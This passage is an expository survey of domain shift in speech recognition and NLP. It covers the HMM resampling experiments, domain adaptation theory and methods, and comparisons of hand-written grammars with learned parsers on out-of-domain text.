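Several audience members at the 2013 talk questioned what resampling had shown. One pointed out that ten people who each say a word once may provide more information than one person who says it ten times. Resampled speech may therefore be easier to recognize than real speech for any recognizer, whatever it assumes about independence. Another said that the low error rates came from changing the data to suit the model, and did not show what a better model would achieve on real speech. Wegmann agreed that he could not promise such rates.

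Others suspected that a consistent speaker explained the errors, since larger pieces of speech keep more of one person's voice together. Wegmann answered that a speaker's voice is a form of dependence that the model ignores. His earlier work with Gillick offers some evidence. When they drew all the frames of a sentence from the same speaker, the WER rose from 0.6% to 2.0%, still far below the 18% on real speech. Some of that rise may have come from small urns, which supplied the same frames repeatedly. Using one voice therefore added few errors when the frames were in random order, at least for read newspaper sentences.

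The most important practical objection was that researchers had already built models of whole segments of speech, which do not assume independent frames, and these had done worse than HMMs when used alone. Wegmann replied that nobody had measured why they failed. Developers could not work out how to replace the independence assumption just from knowing it was false.

Neural networks later partly remedied the problem. Ravuri and Wegmann (2016), in *How Neural Network Depth Compensates for HMM Conditional Independence Assumptions*, applied resampling to recognizers that kept the HMM but replaced the Gaussians with a neural network. Deeper networks had little advantage on independent frames and became more useful as the frames became more dependent. Accuracy still fell substantially as the test speech became more realistic.

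### What 85 people in the industry said

The microphone experiments were part of Project OUCH, short for "Outing Unfortunate Characteristics of HMMs". The project also included interviews with 85 people in the speech and language industry (Cohen and Wegmann, 2013, *Ouch*). Jordan Cohen, a consultant who had worked at IBM and been chief technology officer of a speech recognition company, presented the answers in the same talk.

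The interviewers used snowball sampling, starting with people they knew and asking each one whom to contact next. The participants were between 35 and 70 years old. Most worked in research, some in development and a few in management. The questions included where current technology had failed, why, what people had done about it and whether that had worked.

Many interviewees blamed the acoustic models or the difficulty of natural language, and lack of robustness was another common complaint. They had tried almost every kind of remedy, including changes to the training. Many had tried to improve pronunciations with dictionaries or rules, and according to Cohen, all of them had found it a waste of time. This fits the small gains on Switchboard and suggests that correcting the dictionary did not solve the problem, even if McAllaster and Gillick were right about its cause.

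Cohen concluded that recognizers failed suddenly and badly instead of getting gradually worse. The interviews are useful evidence that experienced insiders, including people whose companies were selling the technology, distrusted it. They are much weaker evidence of how common this opinion was, because snowball samples tend to reach people who know one another and the organizers already considered HMMs inadequate. Cohen also said they had hoped to find evidence that would persuade the government to pay for more research.

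The interviews also cannot establish what caused the failures. The resampling experiments support the complaints about acoustic models, but they cannot test the complaints about language because each one kept its language model fixed.

Wegmann added from his own experience that developers moving a recognizer to a new task had to start almost from scratch, collecting data closely related to the task, and that the new system hardly ever worked at the first attempt. Magerman had made much the same complaint about rule-based systems in 1994, but he expected statistical recognizers to need only retraining.

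## Theory and general methods of adaptation

Wegmann's complaint that every new task needed new data raises the general question of when a system trained on one domain can work on another without new labels. From about 2006, machine learning researchers tried to answer this question with theorems, and others proposed adaptation methods meant to work across many language tasks.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

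Let x be an input, such as a word and its neighbours, and y the right answer, such as a part-of-speech tag. The probability of a labelled example is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Domain shift can change either factor of the joint distribution, P(x) or P(y | x). In covariate shift, only P(x) changes. For example, the word "oncogenic" appears often in biomedical abstracts and rarely in the *Wall Street Journal*, but it is an adjective in both.

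If P(y | x) changes, the same input needs a different answer. *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) describes a case caused by annotation. WSJ annotators tagged names as proper nouns, but the annotators of a biomedical corpus tagged the names of genes and proteins as common nouns, so the two groups would probably have tagged the same sentence about a protein differently.

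The distinction also depends on what the system can observe. Daumé and Marcu (2006) note in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* that "monitor" is almost always a verb in the WSJ but usually a noun in technical documents. The most likely tag therefore changes between domains for a tagger that uses only the word itself, but if the tagger also uses the previous word, "the monitor" is a noun in both domains and only its frequency changes.

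### Importance weighting

Covariate shift has a simple remedy in principle. Let L(x, y) be 1 if the system gets an example wrong and 0 otherwise, and let S and T stand for the source and target domains. Then

target error = Σ P_T(x) × P(y | x) × L(x, y)

= Σ P_S(x) × P(y | x) × [P_T(x) ÷ P_S(x)] × L(x, y)

The second line is an average over the source domain, with each example weighted by the ratio in brackets. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) explain in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that, under covariate shift, standard training may not reach the best model no matter how much source data it has, while training with these weights does.

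If questions make up 1% of the source sentences and 20% of the target sentences, each source question gets a weight of 20 and every other source sentence a weight of about 0.8. In a sample of 1,000 source sentences, the ten questions carry a fifth of the total weight, so an annotator's mistake in one of them does as much harm as mistakes in 25 other sentences.

Weighting source examples fails when a target input never occurs in the source, because P_S(x) is zero and there is no example to weight. Such inputs are common in language. In one biomedical test set of about 13,000 words, some 3,000 were missing from the WSJ training text. A tagger can still use a word's ending or its neighbours to predict the tag, but reweighting the source sentences adds no information about how the word itself behaves.

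Weighting is also unnecessary if the model can represent the true P(y | x) exactly and the source data are enough to identify it. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a recent theorem to this effect. Taggers and parsers of the period were too simplified to represent P(y | x) exactly, so weighting could in theory help them.

Developers have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell source sentences from target sentences, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a sentence a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p ÷ (1 − p), so a source sentence with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. Jiang and Zhai explored this general kind of instance weighting for language tasks in 2007.

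### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume covariate shift. They considered a family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers with a given set of features, and proved that for every classifier h in the family

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source. The divergence d measures how much the two domains can differ in ways that matter to this family:

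d = 2 × the largest value of |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

The maximum is over all pairs of classifiers in the family, and P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the probability that the two disagree on a source input. The last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of h*, the classifier for which that combined error is lowest.

The proof takes three steps:

1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_T(h*) plus the probability that they disagree on the target.
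2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On a source input, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens with a probability of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). If the source error is 3%, d is 0.2 and λ is 5%, the target error is at most 3 + 10 + 5 = 18%.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended this approach to other ways of scoring errors, with a measure they called discrepancy distance.

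### Which terms a developer can measure

Developers can measure the source error on held-out source data, and they can estimate the divergence from unlabelled text. They mark every source input 0 and every target input 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its error rate e. The estimate is

d ≈ 2 × (1 − 2e)

The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is always right.

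This estimate tends to be too low. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable, so a trained one usually makes more errors than the best one would. The method also uses single classifiers, while the definition of d uses pairs, which can detect more differences. A guarantee would require an estimate at least as high as the true divergence.

An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, applied the theory to a tagger trained on 100 WSJ sentences and tested on biomedical abstracts. It compared the original features, random combinations of them, and features from structural correspondence learning (SCL), a method designed to find what the domains have in common.

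| Features | Training loss on WSJ | Estimated divergence | Tagging error on biomedical text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3 |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1 |
| SCL | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6 |

With the original features, a classifier could tell the two domains apart with an error of only about 5%. Random combinations of the features made the domains harder to distinguish but also destroyed the information needed for tagging. Structural correspondence learning (SCL) kept both the tagging loss and the divergence between domains low, and it gave the lowest tagging error, which is consistent with the theory.

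The theory identifies what a designer should try to reduce, but the bound was nearly useless for predicting the error rate. Half of 1.796 is about 0.9, so the bound allows an error rate of 90% even before the other terms are added, when the actual error was 25%.

The remaining term, λ, depends on how well h* does on the target, which nobody can measure without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledged that a developer with enough labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible because reviewers use many of the same words to praise or criticize different products. This assumption is plausible for reviews but fails if two groups of annotators label the same constructions differently.

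### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the last two terms by making better use of unlabelled target text. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. If only one of them is small, then even under covariate shift no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it has.

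One of their examples places the inputs on a line. The source inputs are at the odd positions and all have the answer "no", while the target inputs are at the even positions and all have the answer "yes". Each classifier in the family answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. With many points, any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the source and target inputs, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both domains, so none can have two different answers. Yet the best classifier for the source always answers "no" and is wrong on almost the whole target.

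The proof compares this target with another in which every even position has the answer "no". The learner receives the same data in both cases. The error rates of any classifier it produces on the two targets add up to 100%, so the classifier must be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

Gene names can create the same problem. If a name never occurs in the WSJ, the source labels do not show whether biomedical annotators will tag it as a proper noun or a common noun, and the raw abstracts are the same either way. Covariate shift holds under both conventions, so the assumption is a weak constraint for language, where long inputs hardly ever recur.

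Importance weighting can also make things worse. Suppose the inputs range from 0 to 1, and the source labels are "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" again above 0.9. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. Without weighting, the best threshold is 0.7, so the classifier labels the whole target "no". With weighting, it concentrates on the source examples above 0.9 and labels the target "yes". Weighting therefore raises accuracy on the target from 0 to 100% if the correct labels there are "yes", but lowers it from 100% to 0 if they are "no", which would violate covariate shift. The developer cannot tell which case applies, because the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both.

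These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee but do not show that adaptation usually fails. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* argued that such constructed examples do not occur in realistic problems when the family of classifiers is rich enough. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* found some settings in which unlabelled target data provably helps, although the total amount of data needed can still be very large. The theorems also apply only to learners whose information about the target comes from those two samples, so they do not cover outside knowledge such as what a linguist learns from reading the biomedical guidelines.

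### Structural correspondence learning

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, used unlabelled text to connect unfamiliar words with familiar ones. Their tagger, trained on the Wall Street Journal (WSJ), mislabelled "signal" as an adjective in "normal signal transduction". In other biomedical sentences, "signal" comes before "required", "from" and "for". In the WSJ, nouns such as "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" come before the same words, which is evidence that "signal" is a noun too.

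Features such as "the next word is *required*", which are common in both domains and behave alike in them, are called pivots. The method has five steps:

1. Choose as pivots words that occur more than 50 times in the unlabelled text of each domain.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on the unlabelled text to predict from the other features whether the pivot is present.
3. Put the classifiers' weights side by side in a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to reduce it to a few main patterns. Blitzer and colleagues kept 25 for each type of feature.
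4. Score every word in the labelled source text on these patterns, and train the tagger on the scores together with the original features.
5. Compute the same scores for the target text and run the tagger on it.

"Signal" and "investment" predict many of the same pivots, so they get similar scores, and the tagger applies what it learns about "investment" to "signal". Among words found only in biomedical text, one pattern separated nouns such as "receptors" from adjectives such as "metastatic".

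Blitzer and colleagues trained on about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences and tested on 561 biomedical ones. They also tried a similar method that used unlabelled text from the target domain only.

| Tagger | All words correct (%) | Unknown words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WSJ labels only | 87.9 | 68.4 |
| With unlabelled biomedical text | 88.4 | 70.9 |
| SCL, with unlabelled text from both domains | 88.9 | 72.0 |

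SCL removed about 8% of the errors, and 19% when the tagger had only 100 labelled WSJ sentences to learn from. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable for any WSJ-trained tagger, because the biomedical annotators used two tags that the WSJ lacks, one of them for hyphens. These two tags accounted for 1.8% of the test words.

### Feature augmentation

When some labelled target data is available, a system can learn which patterns the domains share. Daumé's *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007) proposed a simple method that makes three copies of every feature, one general, one for the source and one for the target. A source example with features x becomes ⟨x, x, 0⟩, and a target example becomes ⟨x, 0, x⟩. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on all the examples together.

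Suppose a tagger has two features, "the word is *the*" and "the word is *monitor*", and is adapted from the WSJ (the source) to computer hardware reviews (the target).

| Word and domain | General copy | Source copy | Target copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", WSJ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "the", reviews | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "monitor", WSJ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "monitor", reviews | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

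A tagger can assign "determiner" a weight of 1 on the general copy of "the", "verb" a weight of 1 on the source copy of "monitor", and "noun" a weight of 1 on the target copy of "monitor". "Monitor" then scores 1 as a verb and 0 as a noun in the WSJ (the source), and the reverse in the reviews (the target).

*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes the result as two classifiers, each of which adds its own weights to a shared set. Training normally penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which encourages sharing. If the word "the" needs a weight of 1 in both domains, separate weights add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty, while one shared weight adds 1.

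### A mixture of three distributions

Daumé and Marcu's mixture model sorts whole examples instead of features. It assumes that the source and target data each mix general examples with examples specific to their own domain. Nobody labels which examples are general, so training alternates between estimating the probability that each example is general and retraining three classifiers with the examples weighted by these probabilities. Five rounds were more than enough in their experiments.

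For a new target input, the program combines two of the classifiers:

P(y | x) = r × P_general(y | x) + (1 − r) × P_target(y | x)

where r is the probability that x is a general example. The mixture can therefore rely on the general classifier for "the" and on the target classifier for "monitor".

Daumé and Marcu tested the model on classifying mentions of people, places and other entities in conversations, on finding such mentions in the output of a speech recognizer, and on restoring capital letters in two sets of broadcast transcripts. The source text was news. The "source as prior" method starts from the source model's weights and adjusts them to the target data, much as MAP adaptation adjusts a recognizer's means. The scores are F1 for finding mentions and accuracy for the other tasks.

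| Training method | Classifying mentions | Finding mentions | Capitals, ABC | Capitals, CNN/NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 57.6 | 78.3 | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Target only | 81.2 | 83.5 | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| Both pooled | 84.9 | 80.9 | 96.4 | 95.0 |
| Source as prior | 87.9 | 85.1 | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| Mixture model | 92.1 | 88.2 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

The mixture model did best on all four, although its lead over the prior method on the ABC transcripts was not quite statistically significant. Pooling the data did worse than ignoring the source data on two of the four. In the first task, about 1,000 labelled target examples were far more useful than 23,000 source examples.

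### The 2007 adaptation contest

The 2007 contest of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) tested adaptation without target labels (Nivre, Hall and colleagues, *The CoNLL 2007 Shared Task on Dependency Parsing*, 2007). Teams received parsed WSJ sentences, a large amount of unlabelled text and 200 parsed biomedical sentences for development. The organizers tested ten systems on chemical abstracts and on conversations between parents and a child. Only the chemistry results counted officially, because the conversations had incompatible annotation.

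Dredze and colleagues entered a leading parser without any adaptation.

| Entry | Chemistry, LAS | Chemistry, correct heads (%) | Conversations, correct heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dredze and colleagues, unadapted | 80.2 | 83.4 | 61.4 |
| Best entry on each measure | 81.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 |
| Average entry | 73.0 | 76.4 | 57.9 |

In "Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing" (2007), Dredze et al. concluded that no team in the CoNLL 2007 shared task had substantially improved on a state-of-the-art parser. They had tried removing unreliable features, grouping similar words, combining parsers and giving more weight to sentences that a classifier judged closest to the target domain. Some of these changes helped a weaker parser slightly, but none improved the best one.

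A contest can show what the best available systems achieve on a common test, but its ranking depends on both how good each parser is and how well it was adapted. The ranking therefore doesn't show that adaptation gained nothing. A team that started with a weaker parser could have gained several points from adaptation and still only matched the stronger unadapted parser. Measuring a method's gain requires running the same parser with and without it, as Blitzer and colleagues did with their tagger.

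### How much was due to annotation

Dredze and colleagues blamed differing annotation guidelines for most of their parser's loss of accuracy on biomedical text. The parser got 90% of heads right on the WSJ and 84% on the biomedical development text, with errors increasing most on nouns and numbers. The Penn Treebank leaves noun phrases flat, so every other word in "the New York State Insurance Department" depends on "Department". In "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", the biomedical annotators made "enzyme" the head and gave the other words a structure of their own. The parser attached every other word to "P1-1", as the WSJ guidelines would require.

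Dredze and colleagues then gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns, and its accuracy on the biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%. This shows that many errors involved such links, but not that the annotation guidelines caused them all, because correct answers would help with errors of any origin. Unfamiliar vocabulary is another possible cause. The error rate rose by 4 points for links between two known words, but by 26 points when both words were unknown. Dredze and colleagues replied that most of the unknown words were nouns and so had the same annotation problem. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data.

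The conversations are further evidence that vocabulary was not the only problem. Only 6% of their words were new, compared with 31% in the chemical abstracts, but accuracy was 22 points lower. Nivre and colleagues acknowledged that main and auxiliary verbs were annotated differently in the conversations than in the other data. The use of spoken language may also have lowered accuracy. Self-training, by contrast, had improved parsing of the Brown Corpus, where the annotation followed the Penn Treebank's conventions.

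The impossibility theorems imply that unlabelled text cannot reveal a new annotation convention. Rules could supply the missing information, and Dredze and colleagues suggested writing them for biomedical noun phrases from knowledge of the guidelines. They found this unsatisfying because the rules would not help with other domains. Such rules lacked the portability that advocates of statistical methods had promised.

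### Labelling some target text

In Blitzer and colleagues' experiment, a tagger trained on 500 labelled biomedical sentences got 94.5% of words right, compared with 88.9% for SCL with 40,000 WSJ sentences and no biomedical labels. Some of that advantage came from learning the annotators' conventions, including the two new tags, and these conventions may matter little to a user. Giving the biomedical tagger the ordinary WSJ tagger's predictions as extra features raised its score to 95.6%, and using the SCL tagger's predictions instead raised it to 96.1%.

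Theory suggests that source data stops being useful once there is enough labelled target data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues extended their bound to training on both domains and worked out which balance of the two minimizes it. For a product-review classifier with 1,600 features and an estimated distance of 0.715 between the domains, the threshold was 1,601 ÷ 0.715², or about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Above that, the best choice under the bound is to ignore the source data, however much there is. The bound is loose, so the exact number means little. The threshold also grows with the number of features, which may be why the WSJ still helped a tagger with far more features and 500 target sentences.

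A grammar can sometimes be adapted to a new domain with only partial annotation. Hwa (1999), in *Supervised Grammar Induction using Training Data with Limited Constituent Information*, trained a grammar on the WSJ and adapted it to short requests for air travel information, using annotation that marked only the larger phrases, 17% of the total. After adaptation, 91% of phrase boundaries were compatible with the reference, compared with 66% for a grammar trained from scratch on the same partial annotation and 93% for one trained on full annotation. In the opposite direction, from travel requests to the WSJ, adaptation improved accuracy by only two points, 72% against 70%. Hwa replaced words with their part-of-speech tags, so the experiment does not test the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary. Retraining the WSJ grammar on travel requests with no annotation made it less accurate, so some labels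 were still necessary.

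## Hand-written and learned systems compared

Only a few researchers tested hand-written and learned systems on the same unfamiliar text. In the small test of name recognizers on company filings, both kinds lost about the same amount of accuracy. Larger comparisons exist for parsers, but which kind does better depends on whether the measure is the accuracy lost on new text, the accuracy that remains, or the work needed to repair the system.

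### Three Dutch parsers

*Grammar-driven versus Data-driven* (Plank and van Noord, 2010) compared Alpino, a hand-written parser for Dutch, with two learned parsers, MST and Malt. Alpino's builders had spent ten years extending a grammar that began as part of a spoken dialogue system. Alpino had more than 800 rules, a large hand-made lexicon, and procedures for guessing the categories of unknown numbers, compounds and names. MST scores the possible links between words and picks the tree with the highest total. Malt builds a tree step by step, using a classifier to choose each step.

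Alpino's rules usually allow many analyses of a sentence, so it also has a learned component that ranks them. The ranker scores each analysis by adding up the weights of its features, as a conditional random field does. A feature might be the use of a particular rule, or a subject at the start of the sentence. In a test on 536 sentences, picking an arbitrary analysis gave an F1 of 76.6, the ranker's choice gave 89.4, and the best available analysis would have given 95.7. The ranker achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement. Its weights were learned from the same 7,136 newspaper sentences that MST and Malt were trained on, so Alpino could also suffer from domain shift.

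*Using Self-Trained Bilexical Preferences to Improve Disambiguation Accuracy* (van Noord, 2007) gives an example of what such a small treebank leaves out. "Melk drinkt de baby niet" means that the baby doesn't drink milk, but the grammar also allows the reading that the milk doesn't drink the baby. The ranker had learned that subjects usually come first, and no training sentence contained both "milk" and "drink". Van Noord estimated that learning this one preference would take about a million annotated sentences, so he had Alpino parse 500 million words and counted which words it linked. The version of Alpino that competed with MST and Malt used these counts, an advantage the learned parsers lacked.

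### Measuring the change

Plank and van Noord tested the parsers on about 90,000 words of Wikipedia articles in ten subject areas. They also used 216,000 words from the more varied Dutch Parallel Corpus, in 13 areas that included medicine, political speeches and the internet. They treated each area as a domain and calculated

change = LAS in the domain − LAS on newspaper text

average change = sum of (words in the domain × change) ÷ total words

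Suppose a parser scores 85 on newspapers, 81 on 30,000 words about sport and 87 on 10,000 words about politics. The changes from its newspaper score are −4 and +2, and their average, weighted by word count, is (30,000 × −4 + 10,000 × 2) ÷ 40,000 = −2.5. The unweighted average is −1. Gains and losses can cancel out, so a parser whose scores vary widely between domains can have the same average change as one whose score never changes.

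| Parser | LAS on newspapers | Average change, Wikipedia | Average change, Dutch Parallel Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.76 | +0.81 | +0.22 |
| MST | 83.63 | −2.2 | −0.27 |
| Malt | 79.95 | +0.59 | +0.4 |

Over all 23 domains, MST was significantly more sensitive than either of the others. Alpino and Malt did not differ significantly, so Malt, a learned parser, was about as stable as the hand-written Alpino. But Malt had the lowest accuracy in every domain. Adding the average changes to the newspaper scores gives Wikipedia scores of 91.6 for Alpino, 81.4 for MST and 80.5 for Malt, so a user would still have preferred MST to Malt.

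*Dependency Parsing with Finite State* later reported that MetaRomance, a very basic rule-based parser for Romance languages, performed consistently across treebanks of the same language, while most learned parsers depended heavily on their training treebank. A similar doubt applies to this claim, since consistency is of little use if accuracy is low on every treebank.

The positive changes in the table mean some of the new text was easier than the newspapers, so the figures reflect the difficulty of the text as well as the mismatch. The differences between parsers are more informative because all three parsed the same text. Relative to Alpino, MST lost 3.0 points on Wikipedia but only 0.5 on the second corpus.

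### Doubts about the Dutch result

Annotators had produced the reference analyses by correcting Alpino's output. All the domains therefore followed the same annotation conventions, unlike those in the 2007 adaptation contest, but the method also favoured Alpino wherever an annotator left a debatable analysis unchanged.

The learned parsers also benefited from receiving Alpino's part-of-speech tags for both the training and test text. On a separate test text, a brochure about youth healthcare, replacing an ordinary learned tagger's tags with Alpino's detailed ones raised MST's score from 78.7 to 82.1 and Malt's from 75.3 to 80.6. MST and Malt were therefore using some of the hand-written system's knowledge, and might have lost more accuracy on new text without it.

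A few odd articles also contributed to MST's loss. *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, a longer account by Plank and van Noord, describes three Wikipedia articles about cycle races that consist mostly of lists of winners. Alpino and Malt were very accurate on these lists, while MST had its lowest scores on them. Plank and van Noord excluded the three articles when they studied which properties of a text predict accuracy, but apparently included them in the averages above.

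In the remaining Wikipedia articles, the accuracy of both learned parsers tended to fall as the proportion of unknown words rose, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.28. Alpino's accuracy had almost no correlation with that proportion. To see how much the parsers depended on particular words, Plank and van Noord retrained all three without any features that contain words.

| Parser | Newspaper LAS, with words | Newspaper LAS, without words | Wikipedia change, with words | Wikipedia change, without words |
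|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.75 | 89.36 | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| MST | 83.63 | 73.14 | −2.2 | −0.44 |
| Malt | 79.95 | 73.67 | +0.59 | +1.3 |

MST's sensitivity to domain shift mostly disappeared without its word features, which suggests that they had tied it to newspaper text. Even so, they raised its score on Wikipedia from about 73 to 81. Alpino lost little because the word features were removed only from its ranker and it kept its lexicon.

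### An English grammar against two learned parsers

In *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies* (2013), Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for English, with more training data and stronger learned parsers. Their hand-written system was the English Resource Grammar (ERG), which linguists had been developing for many years. They trained its ranker and both learned parsers on the same 33,783 WSJ sentences. The LAS figures below come from a longer version of the study (Ivanova and colleagues, 2016).

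| Test text | Berkeley (learned) | Bohnet and Nivre (learned) | ERG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 86.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| Wikipedia | 80.3 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| Brown Corpus | 79.8 | 78.1 | 90.8 |
| Essay on software | 78.1 | 77.7 | 90.8 |
| Spoken dialogues | 74.4 | 75.3 | 90.4 |

The learned parsers lost between 6 and 12 points on text from outside the newspaper, while the ERG lost at most 2.4. The grammar's developers had used the essay and the dialogues in earlier work, so it may have been unusually well prepared for them, but the developers had not seen the Wikipedia text.

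The set-up also required the learned parsers to predict the ERG's very detailed word categories. When the researchers gave Bohnet and Nivre's parser ordinary tags and word divisions instead, it scored 91.6 on WSJ, and a faster version of the ERG parser scored 92.4. On Wikipedia, Bohnet and Nivre's parser fell to 84.6, while the ERG scored 91.6. This is the best evidence that a hand-written grammar can lose less accuracy under domain shift, because the two systems scored almost the same on WSJ and the Wikipedia text was new to both.

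Prepositional phrases illustrate why. In "managers sneak massage therapists into the office", both learned parsers attached "into the office" to "therapists". The ERG's lexicon lists "sneak" as a verb that can take an object and a prepositional phrase, so the ERG correctly attached the phrase to the verb. The ERG attached phrases of this kind correctly 96% of the time on WSJ and 97% on Wikipedia, while the learned parsers fell from 83–85% on WSJ to 78–79% on Wikipedia. The lexicon entry for "sneak" applies equally well in any kind of text, but a learned parser needs enough training examples of the verb.

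These tests included only sentences for which the ERG offered an analysis that annotators accepted, which excluded about 15% of the WSJ. If a missing analysis counted as entirely wrong, a 10% gap in coverage would cancel the ERG's lead on Wikipedia. Users could avoid most of that penalty by passing the sentences without an analysis to a learned parser.

Higher parsing accuracy did not always help with a practical task. Ivanova and colleagues used the parsers in a program that finds which words a negation affects in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. On 91 sentences from the stories, the ERG had an LAS of 92.5, compared with 83.9 for Bohnet and Nivre's parser. Yet the program performed about equally well with either parser, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When the program used the ERG, the learned parser supplied the analyses for roughly a tenth of the sentences, too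 few to explain the lack of a difference.

### Whose analyses count as correct

Annotators selected the reference analyses in Ivanova and colleagues' study from the ERG's own analyses. In *Cross-Domain Dependency Parsing Using a Deep Linguistic Grammar*, Zhang and Wang (2009) tested an earlier version of the ERG against references converted from the Penn Treebank, and it did far worse than the learned parsers. With a fallback to partial analyses, it found the right head for 64% of words on WSJ and 76% on Brown. MST, trained on WSJ, found 90% and 86%.

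Much of this gap probably came from different conventions. Even when people chose the right ERG analysis for 222 WSJ sentences, only about 79% of the heads agreed with the converted treebank. For example, the possessive "'s" depends on the noun before it in one scheme and governs it in the other, though Zhang and Wang corrected the most common differences of this kind. The choice of reference can therefore reverse the ranking of hand-written and learned parsers by absolute accuracy.

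The ERG's ranker was trained on hiking brochures, so both Brown and the WSJ were outside its training domain. The WSJ sentences were longer and contained financial terms that the lexicon lacked. The ERG's higher score on Brown therefore doesn't show that it was immune to domain shift.

Zhang and Wang then added the ERG's links as features in MST and Malt, so that training could determine how much weight to give them. When the ERG had no full analysis, they used the original parser.

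| Test text | MST | MST with ERG | Malt | Malt with ERG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ (LAS) | 87.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Brown (LAS) | 80.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Chemical abstracts (LAS) | 53.4 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Parent–child conversations (correct heads, %) | 72.2 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

The grammar helped most with the conversations. In "Did you put dolly's shoes on?", the original parser attached "on" to "shoes", while the ERG treated "put on" as a unit. The gains on Brown were small. Malt's drop in score from WSJ to Brown shrank from 7.1 points to 6.1, but mainly because Malt became worse on WSJ. Its Brown score rose by less than 0.2 points. A smaller drop under domain shift is therefore not necessarily an improvement for users.

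Øvrelid, Kuhn and Spreyer, in *Cross-framework parser stacking for data-driven dependency parsing*, also used a hand-written grammar's output as features for a learned parser and reported significant improvements for English and German.

### The cost of the learned ranker

MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues (2010) isolated how much accuracy a hand-written system loses through its learned ranker, which none of these comparisons does. In *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars*, they kept the ERG fixed and changed only the text used to train the ranker. One training corpus consisted of Wikipedia articles on computational linguistics, and the other of Norwegian hiking brochures translated into English. The F1 scores measure how many elements of a sentence's meaning, such as who did what to whom, the parser recovered.

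| Test text | Ranker's training text | Exactly right analyses (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking brochures | Hiking brochures | 52.5 | 90.8 |
| Hiking brochures | Wikipedia | 36.7 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 44.1 | 87.9 |
| Wikipedia | Hiking brochures | 33.6 | 82.5 |

Training on the wrong domain lowered F1 by 5 to 6 points and exact matches by 10 to 16 points, even though the rules and lexicon were the same. The loss in F1 was similar to what others had found for learned parsers, although MacKinlay and colleagues had thought that a hand-written grammar might reduce the problem.

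This seems to conflict with the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, in which the ERG lost at most 2.4 points. But they used a different score and several times as much training data for the ranker. They also compared scores on different texts, so easier material could have hidden part of the loss. MacKinlay and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rankers on the same text. Ivanova and colleagues might also have found a higher ERG score on Wikipedia if they had used a ranker trained on Wikipedia.

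### What repairs cost

Retraining the ranker takes fairly little annotation work. MacKinlay and colleagues added about 11,000 words from the target domain, or 750 to 850 sentences, to the ranker's existing training data. This raised F1 from 84.9 to 88.1 on the hiking brochures and from 82.5 to 84.1 on Wikipedia. Annotators choose among the grammar's analyses instead of drawing trees, and the researchers estimated that annotating 750 sentences would take less than 20 hours. Counting each new sentence several times in training helped a little more. But they drew their training and test sentences at random from the same corpora, so a developer whose sample matches the target text less well might gain less.

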